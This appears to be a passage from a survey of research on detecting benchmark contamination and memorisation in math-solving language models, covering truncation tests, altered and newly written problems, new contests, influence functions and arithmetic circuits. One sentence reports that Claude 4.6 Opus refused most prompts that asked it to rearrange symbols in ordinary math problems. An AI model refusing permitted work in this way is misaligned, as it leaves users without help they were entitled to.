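Developers who want to penalise a model for borrowing from the literature could check its search logs when it uses the web, but they have no such record of what it recalls from training. If they instead penalised proofs that resemble published ones, they could punish a model for finding a proof independently and reward it for paraphrasing. They could avoid this problem by choosing practice problems that have no published solution. Altered theorems like those of Zouak and colleagues nearly meet this condition, although a model can still solve many of them with a standard counterexample from a textbook.

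## Detecting benchmark problems in training data

Contamination can raise a model's test score without improving its ability. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can solve half of the problems it hasn't seen. It gets all of the memorised 30% right and half of the other 70%, so it scores 30 + 35 = 65%.

A retest on new problems of the same difficulty would give about 50%. If m is the memorised share and a is the model's score on unseen problems, its score on the contaminated test is

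s = m + (1 − m)a

The retest gives a, so a tester can calculate the share of problems the model memorised: m = (s − a)/(1 − a) = 0.15/0.5, or 30%. Memorising them adds only 15 points to the score, because the model would have solved half of them anyway.

The size of the drop depends on the model's ability as well as on how much it memorised. A model that solves 90% of unseen problems would score 93% after memorising the same 30%, so its score would fall by only 3 points on the retest. On a short test, even a 15-point drop could easily be bad luck. If the original test and the retest have 30 problems each, the length of the AIME, chance typically shifts the difference between the two scores by about 13 points.

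### Finishing a truncated question

According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), OpenAI's 2020 search of GPT-3's training data flagged over 90% of the examples in some tests. Outsiders usually can't run such a search, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's output.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025, later published at the AAAI 2026 conference), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first part of each question in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and let them continue. One question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the original, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question.

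The researchers counted how often a model reproduced the rest of the question exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each question:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers | Llama 3.1 8B completes | Llama 3.1 8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
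| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the text of 39.2% of the questions and answered 41.2% correctly. The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests have the same format, but only the 2025 contest took place after Qwen2.5 was released. On the 2024 contest, the model answered 4 of the 30 questions correctly both when it saw the full questions and when it saw only the first 40% of each, which is hard to explain without recall.

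A model may remember the missing words of a question and then solve the problem rather than recall its answer, and many of Qwen's correct answers came with coherent reasoning. So although the 54.6% is strong evidence of contamination, it is not the m in the formula above, because it doesn't measure how much of the model's 72.2% score on complete MATH-500 questions depends on memory.

The test can also flag a model that guessed the end of a question rather than remembering it. Anyone who reads most of the chessboard puzzle can guess that it ends by asking whether the dominoes cover the remaining squares. Anand (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Is Left Matters*, using a looser score that accepts near matches. It flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of MATH-500 questions with at most 8 words left to complete, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left.

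Anand then tested seven models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, most of which the models could not have seen in training. Given 60% of each question, the models never completed one exactly, which supports Wu and colleagues' main result. Given 80%, they completed 8.6% exactly, because many AIME questions end with a short request such as "Find m+n."

A model can pass a contamination test even if its training data was contaminated. Wu and colleagues found that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, but the version with further training completed only 7.4%. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions, then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the models showed weaker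 signs of contamination but still scored higher than uncontaminated models.

### Why random rewards seemed to help

Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, but did little for Llama. To find out why, Wu and colleagues reproduced the result by giving each attempt a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not its answer was right.

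Much of the apparent gain from training with random rewards came from the format of the questions. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 when the questions were in the standard chat format and 72.2% when they were plain text. The training mostly raised the lower score towards the higher one.

To see what would happen without contamination, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, then combines them at random in 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

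45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.000365. Because exact answers are so rare, the reward for correct work gave partial credit for getting close.

On problems with 5 and 10 steps, accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems and none on 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

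Wu and colleagues' explanation involves GRPO's limit on how far one round of training should change each token's probability. Random rewards push a probability up as often as down. If the probability moves more than 20% from its starting value, the limit tends to push it back. A token that starts at 50% can hit the limit in either direction, at 40% or 60%, so the corrections roughly cancel. A token that starts at 85% can hit only the lower limit, because the upper one would be 102%. The limit therefore only pushes its probability up, and the token becomes even more likely.

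Memorised answers consist largely of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so random rewards can strengthen them. In the ten-step calculations, the model typically assigned the answer's digits probabilities nearer 50%, so random rewards had little to strengthen.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the limit's effect is too small to teach a model anything useful, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no such gains in Llama or OLMo, but it rewarded incorrect answers rather than giving rewards at random. The two tests that Wu and colleagues compared also differ in content as well as contamination, because one uses long decimal arithmetic and the other uses competition mathematics. New competition problems would have made a fairer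 comparison. This dispute does not affect the evidence from truncated questions.

### Cutting off the written reasoning

A model trained on a paraphrased problem may fail to complete the original wording but may still have memorized the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a test for this called the Zero-CoT Probe, which makes the model answer immediately, without first writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). With an open model, the tester starts the response with "The final answer is:" and the model completes it, but with a closed model, the tester has to ask for the answer alone.

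Some models can do simple calculations without writing them down, so the researchers also prepared a reworded version of each problem with different numbers. One original problem asks for the average number of pages per book in a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. The new version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model that calculates the answers should do about equally well on both versions, while a model that has memorized 160 should do better on the original.

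Lan and colleagues first tested two models on problems that the developers had said were in the training data. They included paraphrases that kept the original numbers, since a model trained on the original and tested on a paraphrase faces much the same task as one trained on a paraphrase and tested on the original. GSM1K, a set of word problems published after the models' training data ended, served as a clean comparison. The figures show how often each model answered correctly without written reasoning:

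| Model and test | Original | Paraphrase | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.5% | not tested | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 21.5% |

By the formula above, the first row is consistent with Qwen2.5-Math having memorised the answers to about 28% of the MATH problems. Paraphrasing the problems preserved most of its advantage but greatly reduced its ability to complete truncated questions.

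The researchers then contaminated a model themselves by training Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, the model solved 26.1% of the original problems in that half, compared with 17.5% of the versions with new numbers. In the half it had not trained on, the figures were 13.8% and 12.3%.

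When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, the gap on GSM8K nearly disappeared. It scored 95.8% on the original problems, 94.6% on the paraphrases and 96.2% on the versions with new numbers. Lan and colleagues describe this as reasoning hiding memorisation. But the model could also solve equally difficult problems without remembered answers, so contamination can be present and add almost nothing to a score.

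The probe reports a "contamination confidence", which starts from p, the probability of a gap at least as large if there were no contamination. For p below about 0.37, it calculates

B = 1/(−e × p × ln p) and C = B/(B + 1)

A p of 0.05 gives B ≈ 2.5 and C ≈ 0.71. The minimum value of C is 0.5, which means no evidence of contamination. C is better read as an upper estimate of the probability of contamination than as the actual probability, because B is the strongest support for contamination that is consistent with p, and the calculation assumes even odds beforehand.

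On MATH-500, C was 0.98 for GPT-4o, which answered 38.0% of the original problems and 32.9% of the altered versions. It was 0.55 for the later GPT-5.1, which answered 39.6% and 37.6%, respectively. Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI filtered GPT-5.1's training data more thoroughly, but a low score can't prove that. The probe also needs a short answer that changes with the numbers, so it can't show whether a model has memorized a proof, which has no final answer.

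### Problems from after the cutoff

Comparing a model's performance on problems from before and after its knowledge cutoff can test for memorisation without detecting which individual problems it memorised. Ma and colleagues did this with EternalMath, their test in which programs turn theorems from recent research papers into problems with definite answers. They split the problems by whether the source paper appeared before or after December 2025, which they took to be the models' common cutoff. The models did only negligibly worse on the later problems, and they concluded that widespread rote memorisation did not explain the models' results.

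The choice of date weakens that conclusion. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, one of the tested models, in November 2025, so its training data must have ended earlier. Some papers in the "before" group may therefore have been missing from its training data, like those in the "after" group, which would shrink any difference between the two groups.

In a more informative experiment, they put the relevant theorem and definitions in the prompt, and accuracy improved only slightly. Models that gain so little from seeing the theorem in the prompt would probably gain little from having seen it in training. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the earlier papers were missing from the training data, but it is hard to attribute the models' success to recalling those papers. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 49.4% of the problems.

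A problem published after a model's training cutoff is not necessarily new, either. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) recommends removing near-duplicates even from material published after the cutoff. In fact-checking, *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could settle some new claims by combining older facts, and a new theorem may likewise follow from two old ones.

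The two groups also need to be equally hard. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover published scientific findings. It compared tasks of similar difficulty and found that agents did not do consistently better on those from before the cutoff.

### Known exposure

With the MathCONTA dataset, researchers don't have to guess what was in the training data. In the TU Wien thesis *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) collected 50 problems whose solutions appear word for word in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages used to train four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Another 50 problems of similar difficulty came from German textbooks, recent online posts and Mathis's own writing.

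Mathis first tested whether detection methods could tell the two groups apart. Min-K% uses the words in a text that the model rated least likely, on the theory that these should be easier to predict if the model was trained on the text. It was the most accurate method across the four models, but it was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods was significantly better than chance.

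The models solved 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the unseen ones. By the formula above, exposure made the difference on about 10% of the seen problems. GPT-4o scored 64% and 56% on the same two groups, although Mathis could not confirm which problems it had seen. No individual model showed a statistically significant gap, and Mathis concluded that contamination cannot be the only reason for language models' recent success in mathematics.

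The models' success on unseen problems supports this conclusion better than the lack of a significant difference does. With 50 problems in each group, even a true gap between 65% and 50% would reach significance only about a third of the time, so the results are compatible with a fairly large effect. Mathis searched OpenWebMath only for exact matches to the unseen problems, so the models may have been trained on paraphrases of some of them.

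Exposure did not help on the hardest problems. The four open models solved none of the AIME problems, seen or unseen, even though they could have solved the seen ones by copying a solution from their training data. A small model may be unable to reproduce a proof it trained on. Larger models memorise more easily, and Mathis did not measure how the number of copies in the training data affected the results.

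## Altered and newly written problems

Researchers can also test for memorisation without knowing what was in a model's training data. They write new problems in the style of a well-known test, or alter the old ones, and measure how far the model's score falls. But a score can also fall because the new problems are harder or because the model misreads them.

### A new test in an old style

The GSM8K word problems date from 2021, so later models could easily have trained on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote all of them without using a language model, which might have reproduced problems from its training data.

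A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K to keep the two sets equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data came from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

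The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1K, the set of new problems, was 8%. In the Phi and Mistral families, models of almost every size did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. But Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Their training data may still have included the test problems, since strong models gain little from remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues favoured this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

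### Changing the numbers

Writing new problems is slow, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic*. A program then changed the names and numbers to produce 50 versions of each. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the answer is the total price, $31.

The researchers also made the questions longer. In one version of the phone question, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the answer is $18. A further test added a remark that made no difference to the answer. These are the scores for five of the 25 models:

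| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The models' scores on questions with new numbers are mixed evidence for this. Each original score comes from only 100 questions, but the researchers' main statistical test treated it as exact. The researchers accept that their results are not significant under a test proposed by their critics, which allows for chance in both scores.

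Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the largest drops. Phi-2's score fell by about 3.3 times the typical variation between sets of 100 altered questions, and Gemma's fell by about 2.6 times. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The altered questions had slightly more three-digit answers than GSM8K, so they may have been a little harder.

The added conditions mainly test whether a model can handle longer problems, so the lower scores there are weak evidence of memorisation. The problems with irrelevant remarks give stronger evidence. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

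Numbers in school exercises are usually needed for the answer, so the models may have learned to use every number they are given. That would be a habit from the training data rather than recall of a particular problem. Some of the questions are also unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might wonder whether to leave out the donated items.

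Changing the numbers in school problems no longer seems to affect capable models much, as Lan and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math when it wrote out its reasoning.

Harder problems still showed a gap. *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduced RV-Bench, a test that uses 115 problems from MATH and 115 that the researchers rewrote from programming exercises, with five randomly generated versions of each. All of the more than 30 models did worse on the new versions, by about 4 to 18 percentage points. The two best models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, solved 97.4% and 100% of the original MATH problems, and both solved 92.5% of the new versions.

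o3-mini's errors were concentrated in a few problems. It solved all five new versions of 82.6% of the MATH problems. If it had failed each version independently 7.5% of the time, that figure would have been about 68%. For 7 of the 115 problems, it solved the original but at most one of the five new versions.

Those seven problems are the best candidates for memorised answers, but mistakes in the new versions could also explain them. DeepSeek-R1, the much weaker GPT-4o and several other models also had exactly seven such problems, and mistakes in the new versions could produce the same number for models of very different ability. The checking program also required an exact match with the expected text, so it could have marked an answer wrong because of how the model rounded it.

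### Changing the method

For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and had twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds write two altered versions of each. The simple version can be solved with the original method, while the hard version needs a different one. Both had to stay close to the original wording but have a different answer.

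In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a particular order. The second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, so the three must still sit in consecutive seats, with the second presenter in the middle. Two of the six possible presenting orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6, or 1/36.

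Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the 10 wrong attempts, it worked out that the three must sit together but didn't account for the order, and gave the original problem's answer of 1/12.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
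| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The hard versions were designed to need more mathematical skill, so these drops do not measure memorisation directly. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers to hard versions of problems that the models could otherwise solve. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation, in which they included misapplying a familiar technique.

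That kind of memorisation can be hard to distinguish from careless reading. The task in one original problem is to find all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but listed more than one solution. It may have been following the original question, or it may have overlooked the word "smallest".

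The simple versions give clearer evidence of memorisation in one weaker model. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of these in their original form but only 7.3% of the simple versions. On the test-set problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple versions. It had memorised the answers to about 27% of the training problems, according to the formula used earlier for contaminated tests. o1-mini scored almost the same on the original and simple versions of the training problems, at 93.9% and 93.3%.

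The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected many errors but introduced many new ones, and most models gained less than 5 percentage points overall. A published solution can therefore mislead a model as well as help it, at least when the new problem looks almost the same as the original.

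### Harder cases, new combinations and new strategies

The hard versions in MATH-Perturb mix several kinds of difficulty, which *OMEGA* tests separately. Programs generate its problems from 40 templates, at roughly the level of the AIME competition. Researchers can therefore train a model on one kind of problem and test it on another that differs in a known way. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reinforcement learning on sets of 1,000 problems and then ran three kinds of test:

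- For harder cases, the model trained on easy problems and then tried more complex ones from the same template. On one type of logic puzzle, training raised its accuracy by 61 percentage points at the original difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.
- For new combinations, the model practised two skills separately and then needed both at once. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The combined task was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Practice did not improve the model's accuracy on this task at all, and most other combinations improved only slightly.
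- For new strategies, the test problems looked like the training problems, but the practised method failed or became impractically long. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. On one set of matrix problems, the model scored 70% before training and 30 points less afterwards.

In one counting example, the test problem requires a new strategy. In training, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by considering each possible number of c's in turn. The test problem asks for the number of n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Considering every case would take far too long. It is faster to start with the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited copies and subtract the three that need too many copies, which are those that repeat a single letter n times. This leaves 3ⁿ − 3 words.

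These results fit the evidence that reinforcement learning can extend familiar chains of steps more easily than it can produce a new kind of step, but they come from a small model with little training. The researchers tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, only on harder cases. All four solved most of the easiest problems and almost none of the hardest.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that it failed on one type of matrix problem because it guessed at answers instead of carrying out a long but routine calculation. In its wrong answers, calculation made up about 65% of the text for the smallest matrices and less than 40% for the largest. Guesses about the final answer replaced much of the calculation, even though the calculations it did carry out were more accurate on the larger matrices. This resembles the guessing that Gowers described, although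 here the model was avoiding tedious work rather than searching for an idea.

Two studies from 2026 used OMEGA again, both with models of about 7 billion parameters. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that, of 100 problems that call for a new strategy, the model could already solve 42 before reinforcement learning, and 34 were too hard for every version of it. A small model can therefore solve many of these problems, so a score near zero in the original study does not mean that a new strategy is always out of reach.

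*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two copies of a model, each trained on 50,000 worked solutions. The first copy's solutions used varied strategies, while the second's were similar to one another. After both copies had the same reinforcement learning, the first solved 45.4% of new OMEGA problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the second solved 39.4%. The kind of solutions a model is trained on can therefore affect how well it solves new problems, as Gowers argued. But the reinforcement learning included problems of the same kinds as the test, so the experiment did not measure whether a model could find a strategy it had not practised.

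Neither study tested a leading model. OMEGA is therefore useful for seeing which kinds of problem were hardest for small models, but it is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

### When a lower score has another cause

Some tests leave the mathematics unchanged but make the question harder to read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of problems in 13 ways, such as by writing it vertically. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with publicly available weights did much worse. On one vertical layout, Qwen3's accuracy fell to nearly 1%.

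Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell by 52% on average, but the model refused to process most of the prompts that required it to rearrange symbols. It could not get those problems right whether or not it had memorised the usual wording, so the drop alone does not show memorisation.

Typing errors also reduce accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), they lowered the average accuracy of GPT-5.4's reasoning mode by about 15 percentage points, from about 91%. Of the tasks studied, accuracy fell most on GSM8K. The researchers attribute the problem to how a model divides text into tokens. A misspelled word can become several unfamiliar fragments, which makes the question harder to understand even if the model has never seen it before.

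A good test of memorisation therefore needs a control, in which testers make the same change to an old problem and to a new one of equal difficulty. Misreading should lower both scores by about the same amount, while memorisation should cause a larger drop on the old problem. None of the tests with unusual layouts or typing errors described here reports such a comparison.

### New contests

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, so researchers don't have to alter old ones. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. In some of these competitions, the best models did better than the top 1% of human contestants, which they could not have done by recalling the answers. The results also confirmed that contamination had affected scores on older tests.

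The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was harder. It has six problems worth seven points each, and students must write full proofs. The best publicly available models scored below 40% in MathArena's test on the 2025 problems. Unreleased systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points. According to AFP (2025), Google's system worked within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours, whereas its predecessor had needed two to three days to solve four problems a year earlier. Three former medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs. The organisers said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

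A year later, in July 2026, the Chinese company RedNote's model dots-note-3.0 scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the IMO, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced the same score for its own system. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Наздогнав людей* (2026) that only seven of the 666 students scored full marks. Companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam, and RedNote said that the rules prohibited human help. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other AI systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four scored 42.

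These scores are strong evidence of generalisation, because the problems were new and a proof is much harder to guess than a number. But new problems can still be familiar in style. Contest organisers choose problems that talented teenagers can solve in a few hours with a limited set of techniques, and decades of past problems are available online with solutions. Training on them gives a model many examples of the methods it is likely to need, so contest problems may require new combinations of known ideas more often than new methods.

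In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI makes a related point about the 2025 results. It had argued that spring that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve many olympiad problems, and that small improvements might be enough. On this view, the gold-medal scores showed that models had become better at using abilities they already had.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, is further from the contest style. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it, some of which would take a specialist days, and Epoch AI keeps most of them unpublished. The leading models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems, but that result does not apply to current models.

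Models can't find unpublished problems on the web, but a developer may still have access to them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions. FrontierMath's problems also have definite answers that a program can check, so a model may be able to work out small cases, spot a pattern and give the right answer without a proof.

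## Tracing answers to training documents and internal computations

Test scores don't show how a model produced its answers. To find out, researchers can estimate which training documents made an answer more likely, or examine the model's internal computations.

### Influence functions

Researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing a document from the training data, because retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation. An influence function compares the small change that training on the document would make to the model's internal numbers with the small change that would make the answer more likely. The document gets a positive score if the two changes point in similar directions, and a negative score if they point in opposite ones.

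Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, and its answer becomes more likely if the first rises by 3 and the second falls by 1. Training on one document raises them by 2 and 1, so its score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Training on another lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 2, so its score is −3 − 2 = −5. The full formula is

influence = aᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here a and d are the lists of changes for the answer and the document. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly each change affects the model's average error on its training data. For a model with billions of internal numbers, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

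In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model worked out sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they scored the same 5 million documents from the training data, which contained about 2.5 billion tokens.

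The 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they included the answer to only two of the smaller model's 40 questions and none of the larger model's. For those two questions, the steps of the answer were in separate documents.

Influential documents for reasoning questions more often showed a method. The slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), appeared as mathematics or computer code in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger model. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while the influential documents mostly differed between factual questions. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly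 did not show this pattern, so similar wording explains little of it.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures and applied them to new numbers, which is a limited form of generalisation. The documents also had the fault that Gowers criticises, since a page can state the slope formula without explaining how anyone thought of it. The models still learned to use the formula, but the experiment did not test whether they could find a method that no document states.

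### How far to trust the rankings

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data. If the full data had contained a trillion tokens, for example, each document would have had a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample. A well-known fact appears in so many documents that the sample will include some of them, but the solution to a particular slope question might appear in only one or two.

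Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample did contain worked steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but in documents outside the top 500. This is good evidence that the smaller model did not rely on stored answers for those sums. The evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, where the same search found only three such steps.

Influence functions can also miss documents that mattered. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them by retraining small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the omitted sentences highly.

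The results depended on what the researchers had removed. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the highest share was 35% with one text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the top sentences often mentioned only Paris or only France.

Retraining also showed that models can learn facts indirectly. The researchers removed the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that the full text supported fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Some relevant sentences probably escaped the filter, but the small drop shows that the text a model depends on is hard to identify, even for a simple fact.

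*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence scores poorly predicted what happened when researchers changed the training data. Ruis and colleagues did check their scores this way once, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that removing the most influential documents from its later training data reduced its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Their rankings are therefore informative, but a model may still have used an answer that doesn't appear in the top 500 documents.

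A later experiment, which did not use influence functions, also supports the idea that procedures matter. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) divided existing worked solutions into 32 million short entries, each pairing a smaller question with a way to answer it. Models could look up relevant entries while they reasoned. Across six mathematics, science and coding tests, this improved results by 19.5% over no lookup, and by 8.9% over a method that used the same amount of computation. It also worked better than looking up whole documents or complete solutions. The experiment shows that models can use procedures they are given, but it does not show how they use the ones they learned in training.

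### How models do arithmetic

Other researchers look for the circuit behind an answer, meaning the parts of the model that contribute most to producing it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave a model a calculation such as 226 − 68, then replaced the activity of one part with its activity during another calculation, such as 21 + 17. If the probability of the correct answer, 158, fell sharply, that part was important.

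In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One activated on subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even.

Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one rule makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results that end in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the calculations it covered fell from about 95% by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other rules still supported the right answer.

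Such a model has neither memorised every sum nor learned the method taught in school. It can solve a sum that was not in its training data if enough of its rules apply, but a correct answer is not guaranteed. The models in this study process each number of up to three digits as a single token, so a model that processes each digit separately might work differently.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a more organised version of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. A rough path estimated that the sum was near 92, an exact path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, much as people do.

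The memorised part for 6 + 9 was also active in very different texts. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to predict the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model was using a memorised sum in a calculation that was probably never written out in its training data.

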